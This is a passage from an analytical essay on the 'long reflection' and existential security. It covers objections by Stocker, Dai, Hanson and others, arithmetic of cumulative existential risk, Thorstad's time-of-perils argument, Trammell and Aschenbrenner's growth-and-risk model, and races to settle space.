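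The worry about growth is more serious, and it applies to more than the long reflection. At 2% a year, an economy would grow by a factor of about 10⁸⁶ in 10,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so rapid growth has to end whether or not people pause to reflect. If people reason badly when their economy stops growing, any safe and long-lived civilisation will face this problem, including one that follows Larks's advice.

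Stocker argues that good philosophy comes out of particular times and pressures, so ten thousand calm years might not improve it. He also doubts that people could fairly judge what made the reflection possible. Aristotle may have defended slavery because his society depended on it. Similarly, if people could reach the long reflection only by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, its philosophers might not admit that those systems had mattered. This is an objection to the idea itself, because even a perfectly safe society can have strong motives to excuse whatever made it possible. However, such motives make an error harder to correct, not permanent. People eventually rejected slavery, even in countries that had profited from it.

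Dai goes further, listing human flaws that include having no workable moral framework, overestimating our competence at philosophy and strategy, caring a great deal about status, and being easily manipulated by plausible arguments. He thinks humanity needs a long process to correct them, and that the process may fail. Ord agreed with most of this and saw the correction as part of the long reflection. He also wanted people to acquire scientific knowledge so that they would understand the limits of what they could achieve.

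In the discussion, Dai argued that humanity could become secure only after it had largely corrected itself. Until then, reflection could settle on a wrong answer, or overconfident people could end it early, and either could permanently destroy humanity's potential. Ord still thought it roughly right to deal with the current dangers first. He conceded that removing all the traps and then reflecting was a simplification, but he expected the traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He also wanted no formal structure for the reflection, partly because a formal process might itself get stuck.

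Dai's objection is the most damaging to the order of the plan. If he is right, people cannot know that the total risk is low until their judgement has improved, so they cannot rely on security to give them time to improve it. Ord's reply depends on slow traps being easy to avoid. Slow changes leave more time for correction, but they may be harder to notice, because each generation grows up thinking the latest stage is normal.

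### Politics, disagreement and the right to decide

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Koehler asked Ord whether the long reflection might look more like today's tribal politics than moral philosophy. Ord agreed that political discussion today falls far below the necessary standard. He said the reflection should try to track the truth and reach conclusions that people in a thousand years would still accept, rather than merely record the point at which the current balance of power made everyone stop fighting. He thought this might be possible because philosophers and other writers already discuss ideal futures without fighting fiercely over them. He said there would probably be a quiet period before people realised that they could put the conclusions into practice.

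This is a reasonable answer to the worry that nobody could think clearly. It gives less support to the fifth premise, because the calm lasts only while the conclusions have no practical consequences. In the third phase, people have to act on the conclusions, and everyone with something to lose then has a reason to reopen the argument.

Earlier in the same interview, Ord argued that humanity could learn to take existential risk seriously, because animal welfare and environmentalism had become part of ordinary morality within about a generation. Koehler replied that these examples worried her more. People had accepted the arguments about factory farming and climate change, yet both problems were getting worse because the incentives to continue were so strong. Ord pointed to falling coal use and improving farm standards in Britain, but he accepted that whether moral conclusions "actually win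 the day" is a separate challenge. His examples support the third premise better than the fifth.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, questions who has the authority to run such a project. MacAskill wants open-minded and morally exploratory values to guide the future. Schliesser objects that MacAskill and his movement are acting as partial legislators for humanity without anyone's consent. He distinguishes preserving a variety of values from accepting deep moral disagreement, which would mean tolerating people who are closed-minded and do not want to explore. Many of them would find the movement's aims repugnant, and he predicts resentment and political resistance.

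This is partly an objection to feasibility, since resistance could stop people from carrying out any conclusion. It is also an objection to the idea itself, because if a good future has to be one that people accept freely, a group that discovers the right answer and imposes it has not achieved one. Ord could reply that he wants no formal structure and gives nobody the authority to decide. But then the fifth premise depends on billions of people coming to support a conclusion voluntarily.

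People may never agree, even after a long period of reflection. MacAskill has said he hopes for a goal that people with very different values could all support. Stocker responds by citing the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who argued that genuine goods can conflict. Stocker writes that classical and Christian ideals are both attractive, but that in two thousand years nobody has built a state on the classical model without violating Christian morality. Even within the classical world, Athens and Sparta pursued goods that could not be combined. There may therefore be no single best way to organise society for reflection to discover.

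Wiblin had raised a similar problem, and Ord accepted that disagreement might be intractable, especially if ethics turns out to depend on what people happen to like. In that case, he said, the reflection would only need to reach the "best achievable compromise".

Ord's answer defends the reflection as a project, but it lowers what people can expect from it. Suppose two halves of humanity want to fill the universe with different things, and neither sees any value in what the other wants. If they divide the resources equally, each gets a future worth 50% of the best feasible one by its own standard, far below the 90% that defines a near-best future. If their aims overlap or use different resources, both could do much better. The best achievable compromise could therefore be excellent or poor, depending on how compatible people's values are, which existential security does not directly affect.

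### Keeping options open for thousands of years

The first and fourth premises require people to become safe, and then stay safe, without closing off good futures. Stocker doubts that they can even become safe on those terms. Removing the danger of nuclear war might take a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and whether to accept either is a decision the reflection is supposed to examine. So is whether to enhance human intelligence so that people can reflect better. Stocker thinks some environmental damage can be repaired later, but he is much less confident that changes to human nature or the political order can be reversed.

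Stocker also argues that the wait would be unstable. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations. Most of them would be giving something up for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Anyone who expected to gain from settling the galaxy first would have a motive to break the agreement. Each group would be more eager to act first because it feared that others might, so he concludes that everyone would put the chance of completing the reflection at zero.

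That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a group values a completed reflection at 100, getting into space first at 80, and losing the race at 20. If the chance that another group breaks the agreement is q, waiting is worth 100(1 − q) + 20q. This is more than 80 when q is below 25%, so a group that trusts the others enough does better to wait. But if there are 29 other groups, each with an independent 1% chance of breaking the agreement, q is just over 25% and the group does better not to wait. A group that values being first above the completed reflection will not wait, whatever q is.

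Existential security does not rule out such a race. The winners might spread their own values through the galaxy without killing or enslaving anyone, and the result could be mediocre without being an existential catastrophe. Preventing the race would take enforcement, and Stocker expects the enforcing institutions to be authoritarian.

Hanson thinks the wait would need even more control than this. In excerpts from his post collected in Stefan Schubert's *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021), he points out that many small choices are correlated across people and over time, and that within a few decades they add up to changes a society could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing this for centuries would require much stronger coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks it could fairly be called "world government". He adds that people would get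 used to a static world of debate and come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the change, and the regime might last forever.

A permanent debate would waste the future because humanity would never reach the third phase, even if nobody died or suffered oppression and people could leave at any time. Hanson's opposition comes partly from his values. In the same discussion he wrote that he would prefer an unconstrained society of competing brain emulations (human minds running on computers) to an endless long reflection. But his prediction that a static regime might perpetuate itself does not depend on that preference.

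Ord has called this an attack on a straw man. He wrote in reply to Dai that neither he nor MacAskill proposed to ban every new technology or choice until the reflection was over. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading people throughout the galaxy. Humanity could take even those steps during the reflection, once people had found a low-risk version or established that the risk was unavoidable.

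This narrower proposal lets people keep changing their societies in most ways, and it answers most of Larks's complaint about stagnation. Some hard cases remain. A participant in Schubert's discussion asked whether people would accept a ban on living beyond 120 for thousands of years while philosophers considered whether an ageless society would be good. The proposal would also allow the process Hanson described to continue. Laws, customs and tastes would keep changing for thousands of years, and these changes might gradually lead people away from what they would once have recognised as good.

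Another participant suggested allowing changes that are hard to reverse but reversible in principle, as long as people keep a core commitment to seeking the truth. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how much people would have to sacrifice and whether they could coordinate. If any sacrifice is acceptable, hardly anything except extinction is irreversible. This weakens the fourth premise considerably, because a society may still be able in theory to turn back long after doing so would require more sacrifice than anyone would accept.

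People who plan a long reflection have to choose how much change to prevent. Preventing most of it requires powerful central institutions and may create the static world that Hanson fears, but if they prevent only a few dramatic steps, culture will drift while they wait. The reflection may also change what people care about. A reader of Larks's post observed that many altruists form their identity in response to urgent problems, and that people who grew up without such problems might develop quite different values, for better or worse.

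MacAskill tries to find a middle way in *What We Owe the Future*. He describes the long reflection as an ideal, lasting many centuries, and accepts what he calls the lock-in paradox, in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In passages that Hanson quotes, he argues that if nobody intervened, the ideologies that produced the greatest military power would eventually suppress all the others. He therefore wants free speech and a variety of societies, with fairly free migration between them to provide evidence of which are better to live in. International rules might stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate.

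Some of these measures interfere with one another. Larks notes that a limit on population could stop people from moving to the most attractive countries, which would remove the evidence that migration was supposed to provide. That evidence can also be misleading, because a pleasant society with few children might attract people from one with many, and look better even though it could not survive without immigrants. Hanson objects more broadly that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could also impose its own values, and he says MacAskill does not even consider this risk. Competition might eventually make everyone's values the same, but Hanson expects this to happen much faster under central control.

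Hanson's criticism makes the fourth premise hard to satisfy, though it does not refute the idea of reflecting before acting, and he concedes that more deliberation probably would not hurt. A central power that went wrong might lock in a dystopia, which would be an existential catastrophe, so a civilisation that is secure in Ord's sense must already have dealt with that danger. But a civilisation can fully meet Ord's definition of security while its culture is still drifting.

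### Whether advanced AI would leave time for a long reflection

All this assumes that people have thousands of years to think. Another comment in Schubert's discussion was that, on most forecasts, the development of artificial general intelligence and its consequences will be settled within a century or two. People who reflect for many centuries might reach their conclusions too late to matter.

Ord's book did not make clear whether the reflection comes before or after superintelligence. He told Dai that he had envisaged it coming before, and thought MacAskill had too. He wrote that humanity does not have to accept the risk of building superintelligence, and that in an ideally managed world it would develop many narrower, safer tools to help people think, like Wikipedia and theorem provers. The reflection would then need a worldwide agreement not to build superintelligence, lasting thousands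 of years, and Stocker's problem of the first group to break the agreement would fully apply.

Alternatively, advanced AI could do the reflecting quickly. Stocker considers this the best reply to his own argument about instability. He cites estimates that all humans who have ever lived performed about 10³⁶ mental operations in total, and that a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² a second. Such a machine could repeat all the thinking in human history in about a millionth of a second. If moral philosophy needs only computation, humanity would not have to keep the world stable for ten thousand years.

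Stocker thinks that people might make a disastrous choice before they finished building the machine, and that if it worked, there would be no long reflection of the kind Ord's plan requires. The arithmetic measures only the quantity of thought, so it doesn't show that the machine would reason well about values or that people could tell whether it had. Dai rejects this approach because he thinks humans are too flawed to build or oversee such systems safely, or to serve as the standard for the systems' goals.

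This is mainly an objection to the plan's feasibility, and it would not apply to a civilisation that really had thousands of safe years. Under the alternative, people would not have to wait for hundreds of generations, but they would have to decide, perhaps within a few years, whether to trust and act on conclusions they had not reached themselves. MacAskill later proposed aiming for what he calls viatopia, a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. His proposal allows for superintelligence to arrive first.

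## How low the risk must be, and what uncertainty about it does to the odds

A civilisation that wants to think for thousands of years, and then live with its decision for millions or billions more, has to survive throughout. A danger too small to notice in one lifetime can be almost certain to destroy humanity over such a period. Existential security is therefore a much stricter condition than "low risk" suggests, and people who had achieved it might find it hard to tell that they had.

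### How risk adds up over the centuries

Writers usually state existential risk per century. If the risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, and humanity lasts 1/r centuries on average. Ord calculated in a 2021 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *How can we save the world?*, that humanity would last about six centuries if the risk stayed at his estimate of one in six. At a constant 1%, it would last 100 centuries on average, a twentieth of the time *Homo sapiens* has already existed. It would have a 37% chance of surviving those 100 centuries and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

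Ord concluded that the risk has to keep falling. In his 2020 book he imagined a risk of 1% in the first century that falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is then

0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 × … ≈ 90.46%.

The product stays well above zero because the risks add up to a finite total of 10%. When each century's risk is small, the chance of never failing is roughly e^(−X), where X is the sum of the risks over all future centuries. If the risk starts at r and falls by a fraction d each century, X is r/d, so the speed of improvement matters as much as the starting point.

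| Risk in the first century | What happens to it afterwards | Sum of all future risks | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | stays constant | no limit | 0 |
| 1% | falls by a hundredth each century | 100% | 37% |
| 1% | falls by a tenth each century | 10% | 90% |
| 1% | falls by a fifth each century | 5% | 95% |
| One in six | falls by a tenth each century | 167% | 17% |
| One in six | halves each century | 33% | 70% |

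(The sum can pass 100% because it includes centuries that humanity may not live to see.)

A society that reduced its existential risk by a hundredth every century would still probably be destroyed. Ord gave two reasons to think faster progress might be easier than it sounds. Better institutions and habits of prudence reduce the risk in every later century too, so a constant effort could keep lowering it. There may also be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. These are good reasons to think the risk could fall indefinitely, but they don't show whether it would fall by a tenth each century or by a hundredth.

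A constant risk is also compatible with security if it is extremely low and the future has an end. If the last stars die in a trillion years and the risk until then is one in 100 trillion per year, the total risk is about 1%. Ord told Clearer Thinking that the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes is about one in 10,000 per century, which is 100 million times higher. At that level, humanity would last about a million years on average, even if it had eliminated all the risks from its own actions. The risk doesn't need to be nearly as low for humanity to complete a long reflection. With only natural risk, it would have a 99% chance of completing one that lasted 10,000 years.

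The chance of never failing also leaves out when failure happens. If a constant risk adds up to 100% over a trillion years, humanity has a 37% chance of reaching the end, but on average it lives through 63% of the period. A risk that starts at 1% per century and falls by a hundredth of its value each century gives the same 37%, but almost all the chance of failure comes within the first 50,000 years, and a failure that early loses nearly all of the trillion years.

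### When nobody knows the rate

All these figures assume that the risk is known. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested representing uncertainty by giving each of three scenarios a one-third probability, and Ord supplied illustrative risks of 50%, 2% and one in a million per century. Humanity would then last an average of two, 50 or a million centuries, respectively.

The expected duration is the average of the three, about 333,000 centuries, and the safest scenario contributes more than 99.99% of it. But the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is only

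⅓ × 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰ + ⅓ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ + ⅓ × 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 33.3%.

Almost all of this comes from the last term. Ord compared the reasoning to the economist Martin Weitzman's work on discounting future benefits when the right discount rate is uncertain. Both cases require averaging the chances of survival rather than the rates. The three rates average about 17% per century, and at a known risk of 17% the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries would be less than one in 10⁸⁰.

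The example can therefore sound hopeful or alarming, depending on which number one quotes. The huge expected duration is a strong reason to care about the long-run future, but it doesn't make a long future likely, since humanity has a two-in-three chance of dying out within a few hundred centuries.

Survivors in this example would also see their estimate of the risk fall without having done anything to lower it. At the start they would put the risk for the next century at 17%. After ten centuries they could nearly rule out the most dangerous scenario, and their estimate would be about 0.9%. It would be about 0.2% after 100 centuries and about one in a million after 1,000. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord distinguishes between reducing a risk and learning that it was already lower, using climate change as the case. Cuts in emissions made the danger smaller, while better estimates of how strongly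 the climate responds to carbon dioxide showed that extreme warming had always been less likely than people feared. An estimate that falls century after century may therefore reflect good safeguards or the luck of living in a world where the risk was low all along.

Suppose a society is 90% confident that it has reached existential security, where security means a 99% chance of never failing. If it is wrong, it faces some ordinary risk, such as 1% per century, that will almost certainly destroy it in the long run. Its overall chance of never failing is then about 0.9 × 99%, or 89%. So even if a secure civilisation will almost certainly do well, a society cannot be much more confident of lasting success than it is of being secure.

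People gain this knowledge very slowly from surviving. Suppose they begin with even odds between a negligible risk and a risk of 1% per century. Ten centuries without a catastrophe raise their confidence in the negligible risk from 50% to 53%, and 100 centuries raise it to 73%. Reaching 99% takes about 460 centuries, or 46,000 years. If the higher risk is instead one in 10,000 per century, reaching 99% takes 4.6 million years.

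Ord can argue that natural risk is low because humanity has survived it for about 2,000 centuries, but there is no such record for new technologies. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that nobody can observe humanity losing its potential before it happens, so evidence never builds up as it does in most sciences, and the probabilities people start with matter a lot. Confidence that humanity is secure would have to come mainly from understanding the dangers and why the safeguards work. That confidence would then depend on human judgement, which Dai thought people would need to correct before they could trust their own safety.

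### Thorstad's argument about the time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad used similar arithmetic in *High risk, low reward* (2023) to argue that high existential risk usually makes reducing it less valuable, because a civilisation in great danger has little future to save. This challenges the common argument that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable because the risk is high.

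He began with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence is worth v and carries the same risk r of a catastrophe that ends humanity. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four times the value of one century if the risk is 20% and nearly a thousand times if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose people can reduce the risk in their own century by a fraction f, with no effect on later ones. This raises their chance of surviving the century by f × r. If they survive it, they gain that century and everything after it, worth v/r in total. The benefit is the product of the two:

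f × r × v/r = f × v.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating it would be worth only one century, because the following centuries would be as dangerous as before. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. A one-point cut is worth 0.05 of a century when the risk is 20% and 0.5 of a century when it is 2%.

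Thorstad then tried to restore the astronomical value of reducing risk by changing the assumptions. He first assumed that the value of each century grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first. At a risk of 20%, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is still worth less than 5v, where v is the value of the present century. He also assumed that people could reduce the risk in every future century at once. Cutting it by a tenth is worth 0.56v, and even cutting it by nine tenths is worth only 45v.

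The change that worked was to assume what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, a dangerous period that ends in lasting safety. In Thorstad's version the risk is r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a much lower level. The benefit of reducing this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_safe,

where V_safe is the value of living in the safe period. The part before the plus sign can never exceed v, so any astronomical value has to come from the prospect of reaching safety. The table gives the benefit of reducing this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

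| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Benefit if later risk is 1% per century | Benefit if later risk is 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 0.9v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 0.1v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compared this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

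Thorstad's argument shows that people who believe both that risk is high now and that the future is likely to be very long must also expect risk to drop sharply within a few centuries. He looked at three reasons to expect such a drop and found none of them sufficient. His argument is about the value of reducing risk, so it doesn't by itself show that humanity will fail.

He thought the appeal to growing wisdom, which Sagan and Ord both make, lacked detail. Take unity, for example. If a country holds 5% of the world's people, merging all countries into one would multiply the number of people its government cares about by 20. For India and China, which each hold more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. He inferred that unity could make reducing existential risk at most 20 times more important to the governments of such large countries. The risk might not fall in proportion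 to how much governments care about it, and greater unity might also remove the rivalries that cause much of the danger. But even a twentyfold reduction from 20% would leave a risk of 1% per century, which is far from existential security.

Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord attributes only a tiny part of the current risk to natural causes. Thorstad doubted that a few colonists on Mars would escape a hostile superintelligence or an engineered pandemic that had killed everyone on Earth. A civilisation spread over many stars might be safer, because nothing can travel between them faster than light, but spreading that far would take many millennia. Even then, risks that can reach every settlement would remain. If ten settlements each have an independent 1% chance of destruction per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century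 is one in 10²⁰. A single shared danger with a one in 10,000 chance of destroying them all would then account for almost all the risk of losing all ten. Rendall (2024) criticised Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, but also suspected that humanity would not last without "a real game-changer".

The third argument Thorstad criticised was an economic one, that rich societies will spend more on safety. It has since become the most developed of the three. He set aside the further possibility that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks.

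Ord agrees with much of the arithmetic. He told Wiblin and colleagues that reducing existential risk is important but not overwhelmingly so in the simple model, and becomes overwhelmingly important once there is a realistic chance that risk will be low later. His three rates also suggest a reply to Thorstad. A short time of perils doesn't have to be likely, since even a modest probability of one can dominate the expected value. With a 10% probability on the most favourable case in the table and 90% on the simple model, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16v.

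This is a good defence of working on existential risk, but it doesn't justify confidence about the outcome. The same person thinks humanity has only a 6.4% chance of reaching the safe period, because the favourable case has a 10% probability and, in that case, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving the two dangerous centuries.

### Whether going slowly makes people safer

The optimistic view of a safe civilisation depends on its ability to take its time. Whether taking time lowers the total risk depends on where the risk comes from. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, such as living with large nuclear arsenals, and grows with the time spent there. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving to a new condition, such as a world with superintelligence. Waiting doesn't directly add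 to a step risk, and may give people time to make the step safer.

The lower a civilisation's state risk, the longer it can usefully prepare for a dangerous step. Suppose a step has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if people take it today and a 5% chance if they prepare properly, but they face a state risk of 1% for each century they wait. If preparation takes one century, waiting raises their chance of survival from 90% to 94%. If it takes ten centuries, waiting lowers the chance to 86%. The break-even point is a little over five centuries. With a state risk of one in 100,000 per century, they could prepare for more than 5,000 centuries before waiting did more harm than good.

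However, a low state risk isn't enough for existential security, which also requires the total risk from all future steps to be low. A civilisation that expects to take ten steps, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, has only about a 90% chance of surviving them all, however low its state risk is.

### A model of growth and risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models these trade-offs. It developed from an earlier paper in which Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

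They began with a version without policy, in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology and civilisation passes through every level in turn. Total risk is the yearly risk added up over all time, so passing through a range of levels twice as fast halves the risk from that range. Faster progress therefore lowers the total risk if advanced technology eventually makes the world safe. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, as it is if civilisation stops for ever at a level with any risk at all. They imagined a shock returning the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again, and enough repetitions would eventually end in catastrophe.

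This version gives no reason to think that technology will make the world safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore added a planner who decides how much to spend on safety. The main assumptions are these:

- Technology, A, grows at a constant rate and sets the highest possible level of consumption.
- The planner chooses the share of that consumption, x, that people actually enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, either as spending or by not using dangerous technology.
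- The yearly risk is proportional to Aᵅxᵝ, so it rises with technology and falls as people give up more. β is greater than α, which means that a society could always reduce the risk by keeping its consumption fixed and devoting all further growth to safety.
- The planner discounts the future at an ordinary rate, and need not have any special concern for distant generations.
- A number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

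At first people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the risk rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety and the risk falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that income inequality rises and then falls as a country develops.

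Humanity's long-run survival depends on whether γ is greater than 1. If it is, the risk eventually falls exponentially, its total over time is finite, and humanity has some chance of lasting indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and the yearly risks add up without limit. If γ is below 1, the risk levels off above zero. In both of these cases a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies as evidence that γ is above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses a different model of advanced AI and extinction, assumes that the risk of extinction rises with consumption. It finds that when γ is above 1, a planner would accept very little existential risk in exchange for faster growth.

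Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example with γ at 1.5, 2% growth, and a present risk of 0.1% per year that starts to fall in about 25 years. With these values, humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten dangerous years.

This could explain how a time of perils ends, but it doesn't explain how humanity could become secure soon. Even though the planner does everything right by its own standards, there is still a 35% chance of catastrophe. With these numbers, the yearly risk eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, or about a third each century. The total risk still to come is then about 250 times the current yearly risk, so it drops to 1% only when the yearly risk reaches one in 25,000, roughly nine centuries after the peak.

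### Objections to the model, and what it means for a safe society

Thorstad criticised the earlier paper because it treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who think the risk is high mostly blame technology. He added that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also direct them towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner replied that their new model withstands his criticism. The model makes the risk depend directly on technology, which answers his main objection. But its assumption that β exceeds α still guarantees that enough spending can always reduce the risk, and the asteroid example is a reason to doubt that this is true of every danger.

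His other objection was that the planner is unrealistic. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country has an incentive to let others provide it. In a 2019 online discussion of the earlier paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter argued that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, no matter how rich they are. Currie (2026) presents two models of such competition in a draft, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, and finds that competitors may stop racing once they are rich enough, but that the outcome is often still inefficient.

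Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable regardless of how technology advances, and speeding up technology can then reduce the chance of survival from a positive number to zero. They also say that their result concerns speeding up all technologies equally, and that it might be better to promote vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer.

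Step risks, which come from developing new technologies, complicate the result further. The effect of speed on these risks depends on whether developing several technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure with a number ζ. Without any change in policy, doubling the speed multiplies the risk from a given range of technologies by 2^(ζ − 1), so the risk doubles if ζ is 2, stays the same if ζ is 1, and halves if ζ is 0. If a planner responds to the danger, going faster can reduce the risk at higher values of ζ, up to 5 with the numbers in their illustration. But they warn that this depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, such as testing waste water for new diseases. It would not hold for equipment that every laboratory has to buy separately.

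In the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes a passage explaining that this rate can be finite if rapid experimentation is especially dangerous, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The commentary goes further, saying of risk that "It is outrun." The paper doesn't support advice to go as fast as possible, because growing faster than the risk-minimising rate increases risk.

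A participant in another online discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, imagined a society at the foot of the curve, with a low risk now and a high peak ahead. Stagnation might then be better than climbing. Suppose the present risk is one in 100,000 per century, and crossing the peak would carry a 5% chance of catastrophe. Staying put for 100,000 years carries a risk of about 1%, so it is safer than crossing if people care only about that period. Staying put for a billion years is almost certainly fatal, because the chance of surviving all 10 million centuries is about one in 10⁴³.

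A long pause is therefore a very different policy from permanent stagnation. If the society used the 100,000 years to reduce the danger of the crossing from 5% to 2%, its total risk would be about 3%, less than the 5% it would face by crossing immediately. If it waited as long but learned nothing, its total risk would be almost 6%.

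## Which mistakes a safe society could still make

A society could reduce its existential risk almost to zero, pause for as long as it liked, and then choose badly. The tennis term "unforced error" has no settled meaning for whole societies, but here it means a serious and lasting mistake by a society that had the time and the option to avoid it. The closest idea in earlier writing is the slow drift that Ord, speaking to Wiblin and colleagues, called "failure to achieve our potential".

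### Four tests

Four questions help to identify an unforced error:

- Time: could people have waited without losing much?
- Option: could they have made sure that everyone waited?
- Recognition: could they have found out that it was a mistake before they made it?
- Reversal: is it hard to undo?

Whether a society had time to decide and another option to choose determines whether outside pressure caused its mistake. Its ability to recognize the mistake affects whether more care would have prevented it, and its ability to reverse the mistake affects how long it is likely to last.

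In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) discusses two amendments to the US Constitution that make good test cases. One is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 in the hope of preventing a civil war as Southern states seceded. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment to change this, but the states never ratified it. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have seen that they might be wrong and refused to make the policy permanent. The mistake was therefore recognisable, and it would have been very hard to reverse. But the threat of war and the shortage of time at least partly forced Congress into it.

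In the Eighteenth Amendment, Congress wrote Prohibition into the Constitution, so that legislators who had seen its effects would need a supermajority to end it. Williams calls this hubris. The obvious alternative was to give the federal government the power to control alcohol by ordinary law, which a later majority could have repealed. Even so, the country corrected the mistake in 1933 by repealing Prohibition.

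A single bad decision can cause a lasting mistake if the mistake is hard to reverse, but an easily reversed mistake lasts only if every later generation fails to correct it. If each generation independently has a 1% chance of correcting it, the mistake has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 generations, or about 10,000 years. With a 0.1% chance of correction per generation, it has a 61% chance of surviving that long, but almost no chance of surviving a million years. A drift that people could end at any time therefore needs something to sustain it, such as values that change along with it, so that each generation sees less reason to object.

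### Rivalry without danger

People rush decisions because they are in danger or afraid of losing something to a rival. Low existential risk removes most of the danger, but the rivalry may remain. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, gives an example. If whoever arrives first can claim resources beyond the solar system, early settlers would take essentially everything that humanity will ever be able to reach. The tiny number of people most willing and able to grab those resources might end up controlling them.

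Suppose ten powers could each settle all the reachable galaxies, which are worth 100 if put to their best use. If all ten wait until they know what they want, each gets a tenth of the galaxies and uses it well, which is worth 10. A power that settles now has to follow a hasty plan that achieves only 60% of the possible value. If one power goes early while the rest wait, it takes everything and gets 60. If all ten go early, each gets 6.

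Each power does better by going early, whatever the others do. It gets 60 instead of 10 if they all wait, and at least 6 instead of nothing if any of them go early. But if all ten go early, each gets 6 when it could have had 10. In the race Stocker described, a group did better to wait if it trusted the others enough. Trust doesn't help here, because the gain from going early is greatest when everyone else waits. The powers need an agreement they can enforce. If successful enforcement takes everything from early claimants, waiting is better when enforcement succeeds more than five times in six.

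Enforcement might also have to begin before anyone leaves for another star system. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), MacAskill listed the "defence-dominance" of star systems as a route to lock-in. If a star system is easier to defend than to attack, nobody can take it back once a claimant has settled there.

In this example, humanity has time to wait, and the ten powers could avoid the error by waiting together, but competition prevents any of them from waiting alone. Humanity as a whole is the right unit for judging the claim that a safe civilisation will almost certainly do well, because that claim is about a civilisation free to go as slowly as it likes. A world of rivals who can't make binding agreements may have very low existential risk and still lack that freedom.

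Agreement can take decades even when everyone sees the problem. Ord gave Wiblin and colleagues the example of climate change. Governments know that a carbon tax or trading scheme would help, but each wants the others to go first. They also argue about whether to count past emissions or emissions per person, because different rules favour different countries.

People would have similar arguments about how to divide up galaxies, and they might settle on a bad rule. If everyone alive received an equal share and had little chance to trade, many resources would go to people who had no use for them or who would use them to do harm. Some environmentalists might consider any widespread settlement of space a catastrophe, while other people would consider it a terrible waste to keep most of the cosmos as a nature reserve.

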